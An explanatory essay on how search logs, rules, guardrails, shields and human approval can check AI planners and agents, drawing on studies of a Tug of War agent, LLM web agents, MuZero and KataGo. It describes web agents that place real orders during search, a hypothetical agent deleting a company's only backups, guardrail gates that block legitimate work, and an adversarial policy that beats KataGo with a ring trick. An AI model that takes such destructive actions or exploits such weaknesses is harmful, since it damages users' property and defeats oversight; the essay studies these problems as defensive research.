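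The agent's developers tried the method on one game the agent lost, which had 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions. The agent wrongly predicted that the enemy's top base would gain health in 26,540 of these transitions, about a quarter, and it made this error at almost every decision after the first two. It made the same error about its own top base in 2,403 transitions. Immortals appeared without a building to produce them in 663 predicted states, 611 of them at the agent's last decision before it lost. Banelings appeared this way only twice, perhaps because they are cheaper and the agent had seen more of them in training.

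A developer can use counts like these to see where the agent needs more training, and can run the same rules again after training to check whether it worked. Reading a few trees could not have shown that one prediction in four was impossible in this respect.

The counts don't measure how much each violation mattered. In one example from the software's display, a base's health rises from 1,991 points to 1,994, out of a maximum of 2,000, and three points are unlikely to have ever changed a purchase. The agent also won 80% to 90% of its games against the opponents from its training. If its trees in those games resemble the trees in this one, it can make many impossible predictions and still play well.

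Lam and colleagues then asked seven graduate students to write rules. All had taken a course on reinforcement learning, but none knew the game or the agent. After a half-hour tutorial, they wrote 126 rules in about 90 minutes. The researchers judged that 98 of these follow from the rules of the game and that another 12 usually hold, so violations of them would be worth checking. The remaining 16 were wrong. A wrong rule could raise thousands of false alarms across a game's trees, so someone who knows the game well should check each rule before running it.

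Most of the 110 usable rules were about cause and effect. For instance, the students checked whether the agent gave itself a chance of winning after its base had fallen, the same kind of fault the developers had found in 2021. Only about 30 rules came from faulty trees that the researchers had shown the students, and roughly two thirds were original. A person who understands the game can apparently write many good tests without seeing the agent fail, but reading trees can still reveal faults that nobody thought to test for.

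The study had no list of known faults, so its results can't be compared with the recall figures from the reading experiment. It shows that people can write valid rules quickly, but not what share of an agent's faults those rules would catch.

Rules can also refer only to quantities that people can identify in the agent's states. A query about base health works because the states include a number for it. Lam and colleagues know of no reliable way to translate MuZero's latent states into terms that a rule could use, so they exclude planners of that kind.

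### Viewers for long language-model runs

An agent built on a language model may work for hours, and most viewing tools show the resulting text in the order it was written. In *Agent Trajectory Explorer*, Desmond, Lee and colleagues (2025) present an IBM tool that divides a run into turns, each with a thought, an action and an observation, and lets developers mark individual thoughts and actions as good or bad. They report no user study, and they note that trees and graphs are harder to draw and to understand.

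Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew the search tree in *Atlas*. They first interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents in their work, some for runs of more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had written a sample size of 20 into an experiment that was supposed to use 2,000. Another confirmed that an agent had followed the agreed plan, and only later found an implementation mistake that affected the result.

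Atlas puts the user's research goal at the root of a tree and adds a node for each of the agent's turns. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected, and why, and each node links to the related papers, experiments and findings. In the main study, 14 researchers each submitted two research goals, and the agent worked on each goal for 84 minutes on average. A typical run produced 170 items to review, along with 22 postponed options and 6 rejected ones. Each participant then had 20 minutes to review one run in Atlas and 20 minutes to review the other in an ordinary chat window with a document viewer.

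The chat window contained the same rejected and postponed directions, but they were buried in the text. Participants gave Atlas a median of 6.0 for how clearly they could see the agent's decisions, and the chat window 3.8. Thirteen of the 14 reported a lower workload with Atlas, and 13 preferred it overall. Eight treated the abandoned branches as a list of things to try next. Some found the two displays about equally useful for judging whether findings really contradicted each other. Suh and colleagues also mention two related systems, AgentTrails and Graph of Trace, which turn agents' logs into graphs of dependencies. They say that experts who evaluated Graph of Trace found it easier to interpret than raw logs.

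These ratings measure how well people felt they understood a run. The runs addressed the participants' own research questions, so nobody had a list of their faults like the one Khanna and colleagues had for Tug of War. We don't yet know whether readers would catch more mistakes with Atlas than with a chat window. An experiment with planted errors could test this, and could include language-model monitors as well as human readers.

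The tree in Atlas also displays a written search, whereas the Tug of War tree comes from a search log. A Tug of War player can prove that a predicted base health is impossible. A researcher using Atlas might read that the agent dropped a topic because the question was too vague. The researcher can disagree with that judgment, but can't tell from the tree whether vagueness was the real reason.

Some of the faults the interviewed researchers described would be easy to miss in such a tree. For example, the sample size of 20 was set in a line of code. Atlas would let a suspicious reader open the experiment from its node and find that line, but the tree itself would show the number only if the model had presented it as a decision.

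## Can a plan be checked before it is carried out?

The Tug of War researchers read the agent's search trees after its games were over, but each tree existed before the purchase it led to, so software could have searched it for bad outcomes in time to stop the purchase. A log of actions doesn't allow this because it records a violation only after it has happened.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to publish a report that still contains private identifiers. If the agent's plan includes the predicted result, a public report with those identifiers in it, a program or a person can intervene before the report is published. This works only if the prediction mentions the identifiers and someone has thought to look for them.

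### Rules, cost limits and shields

The simplest check applies a rule to every predicted state and removes the branches that break it. The planner then chooses among the remaining branches as usual. If the code is correct, the chosen plan contains no predicted violation. The plan may still cause harm if a prediction is wrong, the rule leaves out something that matters, or the harm comes one step beyond where the search stopped.

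Removing branches takes some care when the agent doesn't control what happens next. Suppose an action leads to a safe state nine times in ten and to an unsafe state otherwise. If the software deletes only the unsafe state, the planner will evaluate the action as if nothing could go wrong, and may rate it higher than before. The software has to remove the action itself, and it needs a fallback, such as stopping to ask a person, in case no actions remain.

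In settings where everything carries a little risk, a rule this strict would leave the planner with nothing to do. A cost limit is more flexible. The planner estimates a cost for each action, separately from its value, and solves

maximize Q(a) subject to C(a) ≤ d

where Q(a) is the value of action a, C(a) is its predicted cost, and d is the limit. Suppose the cost is the probability of an accident and the limit is 5%. Action A has a value of 0.9 and a risk of 8%, B has 0.8 and 3%, and C has 0.6 and no risk. The planner picks B. It couldn't pick A however high A's value was, whereas a planner that merely subtracted a penalty for risk could.

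A cost limit guarantees only that the estimated cost is within the bound. Estimated costs are usually averages, so an estimate of $30 could mean a certain charge of $30 or a 3% chance of losing $1,000. Risks also add up if the limit applies to each decision separately. Twenty decisions with an independent 3% risk each have a 46% chance of producing at least one accident. Errors in the estimates don't cancel out, because the planner can underestimate an action's risk, accept it as within the limit, and then choose it for having the highest value.

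A shield is a separate component between the planner and the world that blocks unsafe actions. Its designers use a simplified model of the environment to work out in advance which actions leave the system able to avoid harm from then on. Checking only whether the next state is harmful isn't enough. A car speeding towards a wall ten metres away hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer brake in time, so the shield has to intervene earlier.

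If the designers prove that the shield is correct for their simplified model, the guarantee holds whatever the planner proposes, so nobody has to verify the planner, which may be a very large neural network. But the guarantee depends on the model covering everything the environment can do, the sensors reporting the state correctly, and every action passing through the shield.

Many guardrails for language-model agents are arranged like shields but are not backed by a proof. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026) is a prompted language model that receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. When it blocks an action, it returns a short explanation and the agent proposes another. Because the guardrail is itself a language model, its judgment can be wrong in the same ways as the agent's.

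### Twenty predictions in a row

Any check on predicted states gets less reliable as the plan gets longer. If each predicted step is wrong with an independent probability of 0.02, the probability that a 20-step plan contains no error is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

If errors are independent, a planner that predicts 98% of steps correctly will make at least one mistake in about a third of 20-step plans. For 95% of these plans to be free of error, the error rate per step would have to fall to about 0.26%.

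Real errors aren't independent, because a prediction that starts from a wrong state is more likely to be wrong too. Learned transition models also tend to become less accurate the further ahead they predict. But if the errors cluster in a few difficult plans, more of the other plans will have none. Many errors also have nothing to do with safety.

The usual remedy is to check again during execution. The agent takes one step, compares the actual state with the predicted one, and replans from there. It will still encounter a wrong prediction in a third of its 20-step tasks, but it won't take ten more steps based on the mistake. If it checks only every five steps, the probability that each stretch is free of error is 0.98^5, or about 0.90. Rechecking doesn't help if the mispredicted step itself does the damage, so the strictest checks belong immediately before irreversible steps.

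Zhao and colleagues tested how well seven language models could predict rule violations in recorded runs. Several models missed far more violations when they had to look beyond the current action, even where their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Accuracy can hide these misses when most actions are harmless, because a model that never raised an alarm would usually be right.

### Web agents that look ahead by acting

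An agent that searches must find out where its actions lead, and the web agent in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) does this by trying them. At each page, the language model proposes up to five actions, and the search program performs them on the website. The model scores a page 20 times, giving 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 for failure, and the program averages the scores. It continues from the highest-scoring page until a page scores high enough or it has examined 20 pages. To go back to an earlier page, it resets the website and repeats the actions that led there.

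With GPT-4o, the search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. Both are collections of copied websites that researchers run themselves, so the program could reset them.

Nobody can reset a real shop after the program tries an action. If one of the five candidates is "Place order", the program places the order to see what the next page looks like. Even if it then scores that page poorly and pursues another branch, the customer has bought the item. The rejected branches in this agent's log are actions it took, whereas those in AlphaZero's log were only considered, so a reviewer who checks the finished tree is too late to prevent them. Koh and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest training a classifier to predict destructive actions, so that the search doesn't expand them, or using a world model (another name for a transition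 model) to simulate the results.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces an agent of the second kind, called WebDreamer. A language model writes a short description of what each candidate action would change on the page, then scores the imagined result. The agent performs the highest-scoring action, looks at the real page and starts again. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls a sequence of real steps a trajectory and a sequence of imagined ones a rollout. In these terms, WebDreamer compares rollouts, while Koh and colleagues' agent compares trajectories.

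On 233 VisualWebArena tasks, an agent with no look-ahead succeeded 17.6% of the time, WebDreamer 23.6%, and tree search with real actions 26.2%. Predicting the outcomes of actions instead of trying them therefore lowered the success rate by 2.6 percentage points, but tasks on the shopping site took WebDreamer about three minutes on average, compared with about thirteen for the tree search. On live websites, where Gu and colleagues couldn't run the tree search, WebDreamer raised success on one set of tasks from 26% to 37%.

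Looking two or three steps ahead worked less well than looking one step ahead, because the model imagined clicking on things that weren't on the page it had just predicted. A model this unreliable over three steps can't be used to check a 20-step plan.

WebDreamer's descriptions of what an action would do exist before the agent acts, so software can check them. But they are brief, and if the model doesn't mention that a form also signs the user up for a subscription, a rule against subscriptions won't flag it. Simulation also prevents harm only while the agent is deliberating, and the agent can still choose to place the order.

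*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) carries out real actions but generally tries safer ones first. It flags presses of the Enter key and most button clicks as potentially destructive. After a flagged action, it inspects the network traffic to see whether the browser sent the kind of request that usually changes data on the server. If so, it discards all earlier pages from the tree and makes the current page the new root.

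Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to be destructive. The program confirms that an action is destructive after the click, which is early enough to keep the search from returning to pages that may have changed but too late for the user to stop the action. Both checks could also miss a link that cancels a booking as soon as it opens, because the program treats links as safe and simple page requests as harmless. Still, Dihan and colleagues found that none of the five earlier tree-search agents they compared had any special handling for destructive actions.

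### Do predictions make agents safer?

Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding a gate to four language-model agents. Before each eligible action, a second copy of the model predicted the consequences. If they were bad enough, the gate blocked the action and the agent had to propose another. The agents worked on digital office tasks, with separate scores from 0 to 100 for following the rules and for completing the task, and on simulated household tasks, measured by the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe. The table gives each result without the gate and then with it.

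| Model | Following rules (office) | Completing tasks (office) | Safe successes (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

With the gate, all four models followed the office rules better, but three completed less of the work. In the household tasks, only Gemini improved, though small differences there may not mean much. In another version of the experiment, agents could choose whether to ask for a prediction. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for one in the household tasks, but its share of safe successes still fell from 27.5% to 22.0%. The gate also multiplied the amount of text to process by 6.3 in the office tasks and by 3.2 in the household tasks.

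The researchers then replaced the predictions given to Qwen with irrelevant text. Qwen followed the office rules slightly better than it had with genuine predictions, but its completion score fell by 10.5 points. When they inverted the predictions instead, its score for following rules rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that gets hardly anything done has few chances to break a rule, so at least some of the gate's benefit seems to come from obstructing the agent rather than from foresight.

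More accurate predictions didn't solve the problem either. In one condition, the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave Qwen the actual result. Qwen scored 84.7 for following rules, about the same as with ordinary predictions, because it still broke rules later in the run.

Other builders of such guardrails report related problems. According to *SafePred* (2026), such a guardrail is limited by its model's reasoning and by the safety policy that people write for it. *DreamGuard* (2026) replaces the language-model predictions with a small network that keeps a running estimate of risk. Each check then takes less compute but, as with MuZero's latent states, leaves a human reviewer little to read.

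### Asking a person to approve the plan

A person reviewing a plan can object to things that nobody wrote a rule for. But their approval protects the user only if the plan includes the details that matter, the person notices any problems, and the agent then follows the plan.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the last two conditions with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, and carried them out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

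About half of the participants, 127 people, saw the plans as the agent had written them and couldn't edit them. Averaged over the tasks, they were as likely to trust a flawed plan as a correct one (87% in both cases).

This is slightly unfair to the participants, since a flawed plan could still work. The credit card task ended correctly in 78% of the fully automatic runs. In a currency task, however, the plan combined two transactions into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so every unedited plan failed, yet between 80% and 89% of the people in each group trusted the plan.

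Letting people edit the plans had mixed results. The currency plan's average rating rose from 2.0 to about 2.4 out of 5, and the task now succeeded for 10% to 13% of people. All three correct plans got worse on average.

Even when the agent had a high-quality plan, it ended with the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases. Nearly all of these failures occurred because the agent got details wrong, such as a value in a form, or failed to produce a valid action. On a travel task, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could approve or correct each action as it came up got the right result 22% to 23% of the time on this task, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't intervene.

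The participants were online workers who earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan or correct result, and the money in the tasks wasn't real. People might read more carefully if their own savings were at stake. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. A newer agent would presumably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes might be harder to spot.

Software can do part of the reviewer's job. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) notes that a language model's plan may include a step that isn't possible at that point, or may never reach the goal, and that a plan revised after user feedback can still be wrong. If the task has a formal description, a program can detect impossible steps and plans that don't reach the goal, so the person can concentrate on whether the plan is what they want. A program can also compare each action with the approved plan and ask for approval again when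 the agent departs from it.

### Proving that a plan is safe

The most ambitious proposal is to replace approval with a quantitative guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems with three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification. The guarantee could be a proof or, for instance, an upper limit on the probability of harm.

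A proof is attractive because it covers every situation in the model, while testers can try only some. Proponents say the model needs to include only the effects that matter for the specification, and that it can err on the side of caution. For example, if engineers don't know how slippery a road will be, they can model every plausible level of grip, and a braking plan that is safe at all of those levels is safe at the real one.

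The main objection is that an accurate model is hard to build, and a proof about the model holds in the world only as far as the model is accurate. Nobody can write down how every website, employee and customer will respond to an office agent the way programmers can write down the rules of chess. A model that allows for every conceivable reaction will leave the agent with no plan that it can prove safe. In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns against inferring safety from a model's predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

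One answer is to learn the model and measure its error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act, while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers learned such models with a measurable error.

A measured error still has to be very small. Suppose that, in every state, the model's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most 0.02 in total. If a verifier proves that a 20-step plan is always safe in the model, the plan's probability of staying safe in reality could be as low as 0.98^20, the same 0.67 as before. Engineers might achieve a much smaller error for a robot arm in a closed cell, but an agent on the open web keeps reaching pages where nobody has measured the error.

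## What does a complete search log leave out?

All the checks described so far work on what the planner recorded. Even if the log records every simulation, prior and value, and a rerun reproduces the whole tree, a developer won't learn from it what the search would have found in branches it never entered, why the network valued a position as it did, or how a plan would affect things that the planner's states don't describe. If the planner uses latent states, the developer may not even know what futures it predicted.

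### Moves the search never tried

In the earlier example, a program with 100 simulations chose A over B and never visited C, which had a prior of 0.01. The log lists C's prior and its visit count of zero, but nothing about the positions after C, because the program never computed them.

More simulations would have reached C eventually. An unvisited move has a value of 0 in this program, so C's score is just its exploration bonus, which grows with the number of simulations, N. The search tries C when that bonus overtakes the scores of A and B. If A and B keep their averages of 0.55 and 0.50, their scores will have sunk to about 0.58 by then, so the condition is

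1.5 × 0.01 × √N ≈ 0.58

and N is about 1,500. If C's prior were 1 in 10,000, the first visit would come after more than 13 million simulations. At the 80,000 positions a second that AlphaZero managed in chess, that is almost three minutes for one move.

That first visit can change which move the program plays. Suppose C's true value is 0.9, and the network estimates it correctly on the first visit. C's average is then so far above the others that every further simulation goes to C, and it becomes the most-visited move after about 2,700 simulations in total. A program that stopped at 1,400 would have played A, which would have looked clearly best with about 1,130 visits, against 270 for B and none for C.

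These numbers depend heavily on the starting value given to unvisited moves. If it were 0.5 instead of 0, C would get its first visit after about 120 simulations, or about 120,000 with the smaller prior. A developer who wants to know how much the priors hid therefore needs to check the starting value too.

Unexplored moves deeper in the tree are harder to notice. Only 68 simulations went through A, and these were split among the opponent's replies. If those replies are worth about 0.45 to the opponent, a reply with a prior of 1 in 10,000 isn't tried until about 9 million simulations have gone through A. The program could play A without ever searching the reply that refutes it.

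A developer can rerun the search and force one visit to every move. On a full-sized Go board, this takes at most 361 evaluations for the next move, about 130,000 for every sequence of two moves, and 47 million for every sequence of three. Nobody can do this very deep into the search, which is why programs use priors. A single forced visit also helps only if the network gives a good move a high value on its first evaluation. And when a ranker or a language model shortlists candidates, as in the Tug of War agent and the web agents, the rejected options don't appear in the log, so a developer can't force a visit to them.

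### Lee Sedol's move 78

AlphaGo, DeepMind's forerunner of AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in a five-game Go match in March 2016. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) called the result a milestone for AI. In the game that Lee won, AlphaGo was ahead until Lee played move 78, a wedge in the centre of the board.

The AlphaGo team later put the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000, in a statement that History of Information reproduces. On a Go forum, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude recalled an interview in which Hassabis put the chance below 1 in 10,000. Uberdude concluded that few of AlphaGo's simulations could have included the wedge before Lee played it, and guessed that the number came from the policy network, which would make it a prior. That is plausible, because the policy network began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players,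 but the team's statement doesn't confirm it. AlphaGo's search also differed in detail from the formula above, so the figure of 13 million simulations doesn't apply to it.

When AlphaGo chose its poor reply, move 79, it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. That estimate fell sharply only at move 87, and AlphaGo later resigned. According to WFDD's *after three losses master go player scores win against computer*, a public radio report, the program had overrated its chances because it hadn't properly assessed the significance of Lee's move.

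An unexplored branch can explain why AlphaGo let Lee play the wedge, but not why it answered so badly. Once Lee had played the wedge, the resulting position was the root of the next search. As Uberdude noted, AlphaGo would have had less earlier analysis to reuse than usual, but it could now search the position directly, and it still rated its position as winning. Either it overlooked the right replies, or it misjudged the positions they led to. David Ormerod, a Go commentator, suspected that the search had pruned an important line. Aja Huang of DeepMind later said that the team had fixed the weakness and that the repaired program kept its advantage after move 78. If so, a good reply existed and AlphaGo failed to find it.

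In its statement, the team gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, that a human would play move 37 of the second game, one of the most admired moves of the match, yet AlphaGo found it. Either long odds don't always keep a move out of the search, or these odds weren't the priors the search used. The visit counts would show which, so a reviewer should check them before attributing a mistake to a low prior.

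### One number for a whole position

The network that evaluates a position takes in the whole board and returns a single number. A value of 0.55 might mean that the program has a small lead in a quiet position, or that it is in a fight it will win 55% of the time and otherwise lose badly. The log entry at the end of a branch looks the same in both cases.

Even good play can be hard to follow. Commentators thought AlphaGo's move 167 in the second game was a blatant mistake. AlphaGo tries to maximise its chance of winning and ignores the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. A move that gives away points may therefore have been the safest. The log would show a high value for such a move, but not what made the position safe.

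Wrong values are a bigger problem, and the Go program KataGo had some that were badly wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo is built much like AlphaZero, with the rules programmed in, so every state in its search tree is an ordinary Go board.

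During training, the adversary could run positions through KataGo's network but couldn't see the numbers inside it. This training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own. In games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It loses to human amateurs, but it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Developers of the Tug of War agent found faults by looking for such sudden drops, but here the drop came when the game was already lost. In some games, the estimate swung wildly up and down first, which might have alerted a reader a little sooner.

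A strong player who knew the trick could look at the boards in KataGo's log and see that the ring was in danger. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. But the log contains no explanation for the 99%, so a reader who didn't know the trick would have had little reason to doubt it. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo to analyse their games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

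To find out where the error arose, the researchers had to examine the network's internal activity. They compared its activity on two boards that differed by one stone, which completed a ring on one of them. The activity was fairly similar at layer 25 but clearly different in a few channels at layer 26. A version of KataGo trained on ring positions differed from the original in the same channels. These findings locate the error but don't really explain it, and none of them could have come from a search log.

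Besides the value, a log could store the predictions KataGo's network makes about which player will end up owning each point on the board. These predictions help with training, but KataGo doesn't use them to choose moves. If they showed KataGo owning the points in the doomed ring, a reader would know which stones to examine. That would help the reader find the network's mistake, but it wouldn't show how the network arrived at the value.

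### Why more search didn't save KataGo

The usual remedy for a bad estimate is to search further, which helped KataGo. The table shows how often adversaries beat several versions of KataGo at different numbers of simulations ("visits") per move. The researchers retrained or fine-tuned the adversary for each repaired version.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
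| Original, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| Original, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| First repair, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| First repair, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost most of its games. The figures for one million and ten million visits are rough because they come from only 50 games each.

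The network's error probably persists through so much search because it affects a whole region of the tree. If the network gives about 0.99 to every position in which the ring is still standing, the values the search backs up from those positions are all about 0.99, and so is their average. Extra simulations repeat the same error until one gets as far as the capture and returns a different value.

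The KataGo team first tried to repair the network by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against the repaired network, even at just 32 visits. But after more training, the adversary found a slightly different version of the trick and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Each percentage point of wins took more computing power against the repaired network, so Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might make attacks impractical.

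*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from that adversary to the training data. The researchers then produced another adversary, which favours a bigger, oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The study concludes that training on such positions had not removed the weakness at the scale KataGo used. Later networks may have done better.

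Go may also be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The adversary did far worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are also stronger than any human. But people have since beaten both by deliberately using the adversary's method, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

### What the state doesn't describe

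A planner can have accurate values, explore every branch, and still do harm that its log doesn't show. For example, an agent might have to free up space on a company's server. Its state consists of three numbers: free disk space, services running, and minutes spent. It starts at (10 GB, 12, 0) and considers two plans.

| Plan | Free space | Services running | Minutes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
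| Delete folder 7 | 50 GB | 12 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Delete folder 12 | 50 GB | 12 | 2 | 0.90 |

Folder 7 contains old downloads, and folder 12 contains the company's only backups. The state has no number for backups, so both plans lead to the same state and get the same value. Many search programs save work by storing identical states only once, and in such a program the two branches would share a single entry.

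If the two options tie, the agent might delete either folder. If deleting the backups took one minute rather than two, it would always delete them. The planner doesn't count the loss of anything missing from the state, so it will accept any such loss for the smallest gain in something it does count.

The checks from the previous section don't help here. No rule about predicted states can protect the backups, because none of the three numbers changes when they disappear. A cost estimate calculated from the state misses their loss for the same reason. Comparing the prediction with reality after the deletion doesn't help either, because the server has 50 GB free and 12 services running after two minutes, as predicted.

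The log does record the action, so an administrator who remembers what is in folder 12 could object. But the log doesn't show what the folder contains, so a reviewer who knows only the folder numbers has no reason to prefer one plan to the other.

The developer could add a number for backups, and then for customer records, unsaved work and so on, but would have to think of each one in advance. On a computer, the developer could be more thorough by simulating each plan on a copy of the disk and listing every file that changes. The list may run to thousands of files, most of them unimportant, but it would include the backups. There is no such list for a robot in a warehouse.

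A planner that learns its own states can develop gaps like this without anyone choosing them. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) explain in *What model does MuZero learn?* that MuZero's training aims at a "value-equivalent" model, which only needs to get the rewards and values right. This is an advantage because a model that must predict every pixel of a game uses much of its capacity on scenery. But if losing the backups doesn't affect the reward, nothing in the training pushes the network to represent them.

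### How MuZero predicts without a picture

MuZero splits its work among three networks, usually written h, g and f:

s₀ = h(o)

(r₁, s₁) = g(s₀, a₁)

(p₁, v₁) = f(s₁)

The representation network, h, turns the observation o, such as a board or several frames of a video game, into the first latent state, s₀. The dynamics network, g, takes that state and a possible action, a₁, and predicts the reward r₁ and the next latent state, s₁. The prediction network, f, turns a latent state into the priors p₁ and the value v₁ that guide the search. To look further ahead, MuZero applies g again to s₁ and another action.

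In training, MuZero starts from a recorded position and uses g to follow the actions it took for a few steps. It adjusts all three networks together so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the values match the eventual results, and the priors match the visit counts from its searches. The standard training method doesn't compare s₁ with the position that actually came next, so a latent state needn't describe a real board.

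*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, the study that decoded latent states in Gomoku, also covered Go on a small board and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The researchers added a decoder to MuZero's three networks and trained all four together, so that the decoder learned to turn latent states back into boards or screens. They then compared the decoded images with the real ones.

In the board games, the decoded boards were accurate for a few steps and blurry after 20. The Atari pictures were worse and deteriorated faster, especially for small moving objects such as ghosts and balls. MuZero looked only five steps ahead in training, and the Atari predictions became much less reliable beyond that. The pictures were also worse for positions from early in training, which the finished program rarely reached.

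The decoder had little consistent effect on how well MuZero played. Board-game results are in Elo points, a rating scale on which the version without a decoder has 1,000. Atari results are average game scores.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The evidence comes from small networks and only five games, so producing pictures might have greater drawbacks in a large system. The results are still encouraging for anyone who wants planners that people can read.

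### Playing well with wrong predictions

MuZero plays these games well even though its predictions go wrong, partly because a search averages many values. In Go, individual values became less accurate as MuZero looked further ahead, but some were too high and others too low, so the average over 15 or 30 steps was much closer to the truth than a single value. Gomoku showed a similar pattern, and its errors stopped growing after a while. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, but the errors levelled off too.

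*Demystifying MuZero Planning* argues mathematically that enough simulations will still find the best action, as long as the average error in the value estimates shrinks towards zero. This is because, if each estimate is the true value plus an error, an action's average estimate is its true value plus the average error. KataGo's errors in ring positions did not meet this condition, since they all pointed the same way and averaging could not remove them.

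MuZero has no built-in rules that stop its search when a game ends, so its tree continues past that point, as the Tug of War agent's tree once did. In one Gomoku search, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded board was blurry, but the value still correctly favoured Black. On average, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end. Continuing past the end would look like a serious fault to someone reading the tree, but in this case it probably did no harm.

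More search isn't always better when the model is wrong. With more simulations, MuZero played better at Go and Gomoku and equally well at Pong, where its score was already nearly perfect. At Breakout and Ms. Pacman, it played worse once it used thousands of simulations per move. The researchers suspect that errors from deeper parts of the tree eventually outweighed the benefits. Oh also warns that errors in MuZero's learned dynamics can bias searches over long horizons.

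He and colleagues tested the model more directly, on Breakout and two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Starting from real states, they followed the same actions in the model and in the real environment and compared the total rewards. One-step predictions were very accurate, but the errors grew with each further step, even for the kind of actions that MuZero normally takes. The errors were larger still for action sequences it rarely takes.

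The priors hide this weakness by steering the search towards familiar actions, for which the model is most accurate. When the researchers gave every action the same prior, planning with the learned model worked to some extent on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. To test the model without help from the value network, which ordinary MuZero would have had, they had also replaced that network with random play inside the model.

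MuZero's learned model makes unexplored branches harder to investigate. If a developer forces the search to visit an unexplored move C in a program with built-in rules, the resulting position is correct and only its value is in doubt. In MuZero, C's low prior usually means that the model was trained on few moves like it, so even the predicted position may be wrong. If the forced visit returns a high value for C, the developer can't tell whether the search missed a good move or the model's prediction was wrong.

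### What a decoded picture leaves open

The decoder and the prediction network read the same latent state, but they may use different parts of it. Suppose a latent state has just two numbers, one encoding the layout of the board and the other encoding who is winning. The decoder could reconstruct the board perfectly from the first number, while the prediction network takes its value estimate from the second. If the second number were wrong, the decoded board would still look correct, but the system could choose a terrible move.

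Results from the decoding study suggest that, in real networks, the quality of decoded pictures doesn't always match the accuracy of the values. In Breakout, where the player hits a ball with a paddle, the decoder couldn't draw the ball even with no look-ahead, yet MuZero scored 359 on average. The network presumably had some information about the ball that the decoder didn't recover. For positions after the end of a Gomoku game, the decoded boards were unrecognisable but the values were accurate.

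The quality of the pictures also depends on how much weight the decoder gets in training. The Breakout pictures were mostly wrong at low weights and much better at higher ones, but the scores showed no clear trend. Oh describes reconstruction as a design choice that trades off staying close to what the system observes against leaving out detail. A clear picture may therefore show detail that is in the latent state only because training forced it in, and decoding an ordinary MuZero might reveal much less.

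To test whether the value depends on something in the picture, the developer could change the latent state until one stone disappears from the decoded board, run the prediction network again, and see whether the value changes as it should. The test would need care, because changing the latent state could also affect things that the decoder doesn't draw. Neither study of MuZero reports such a test.

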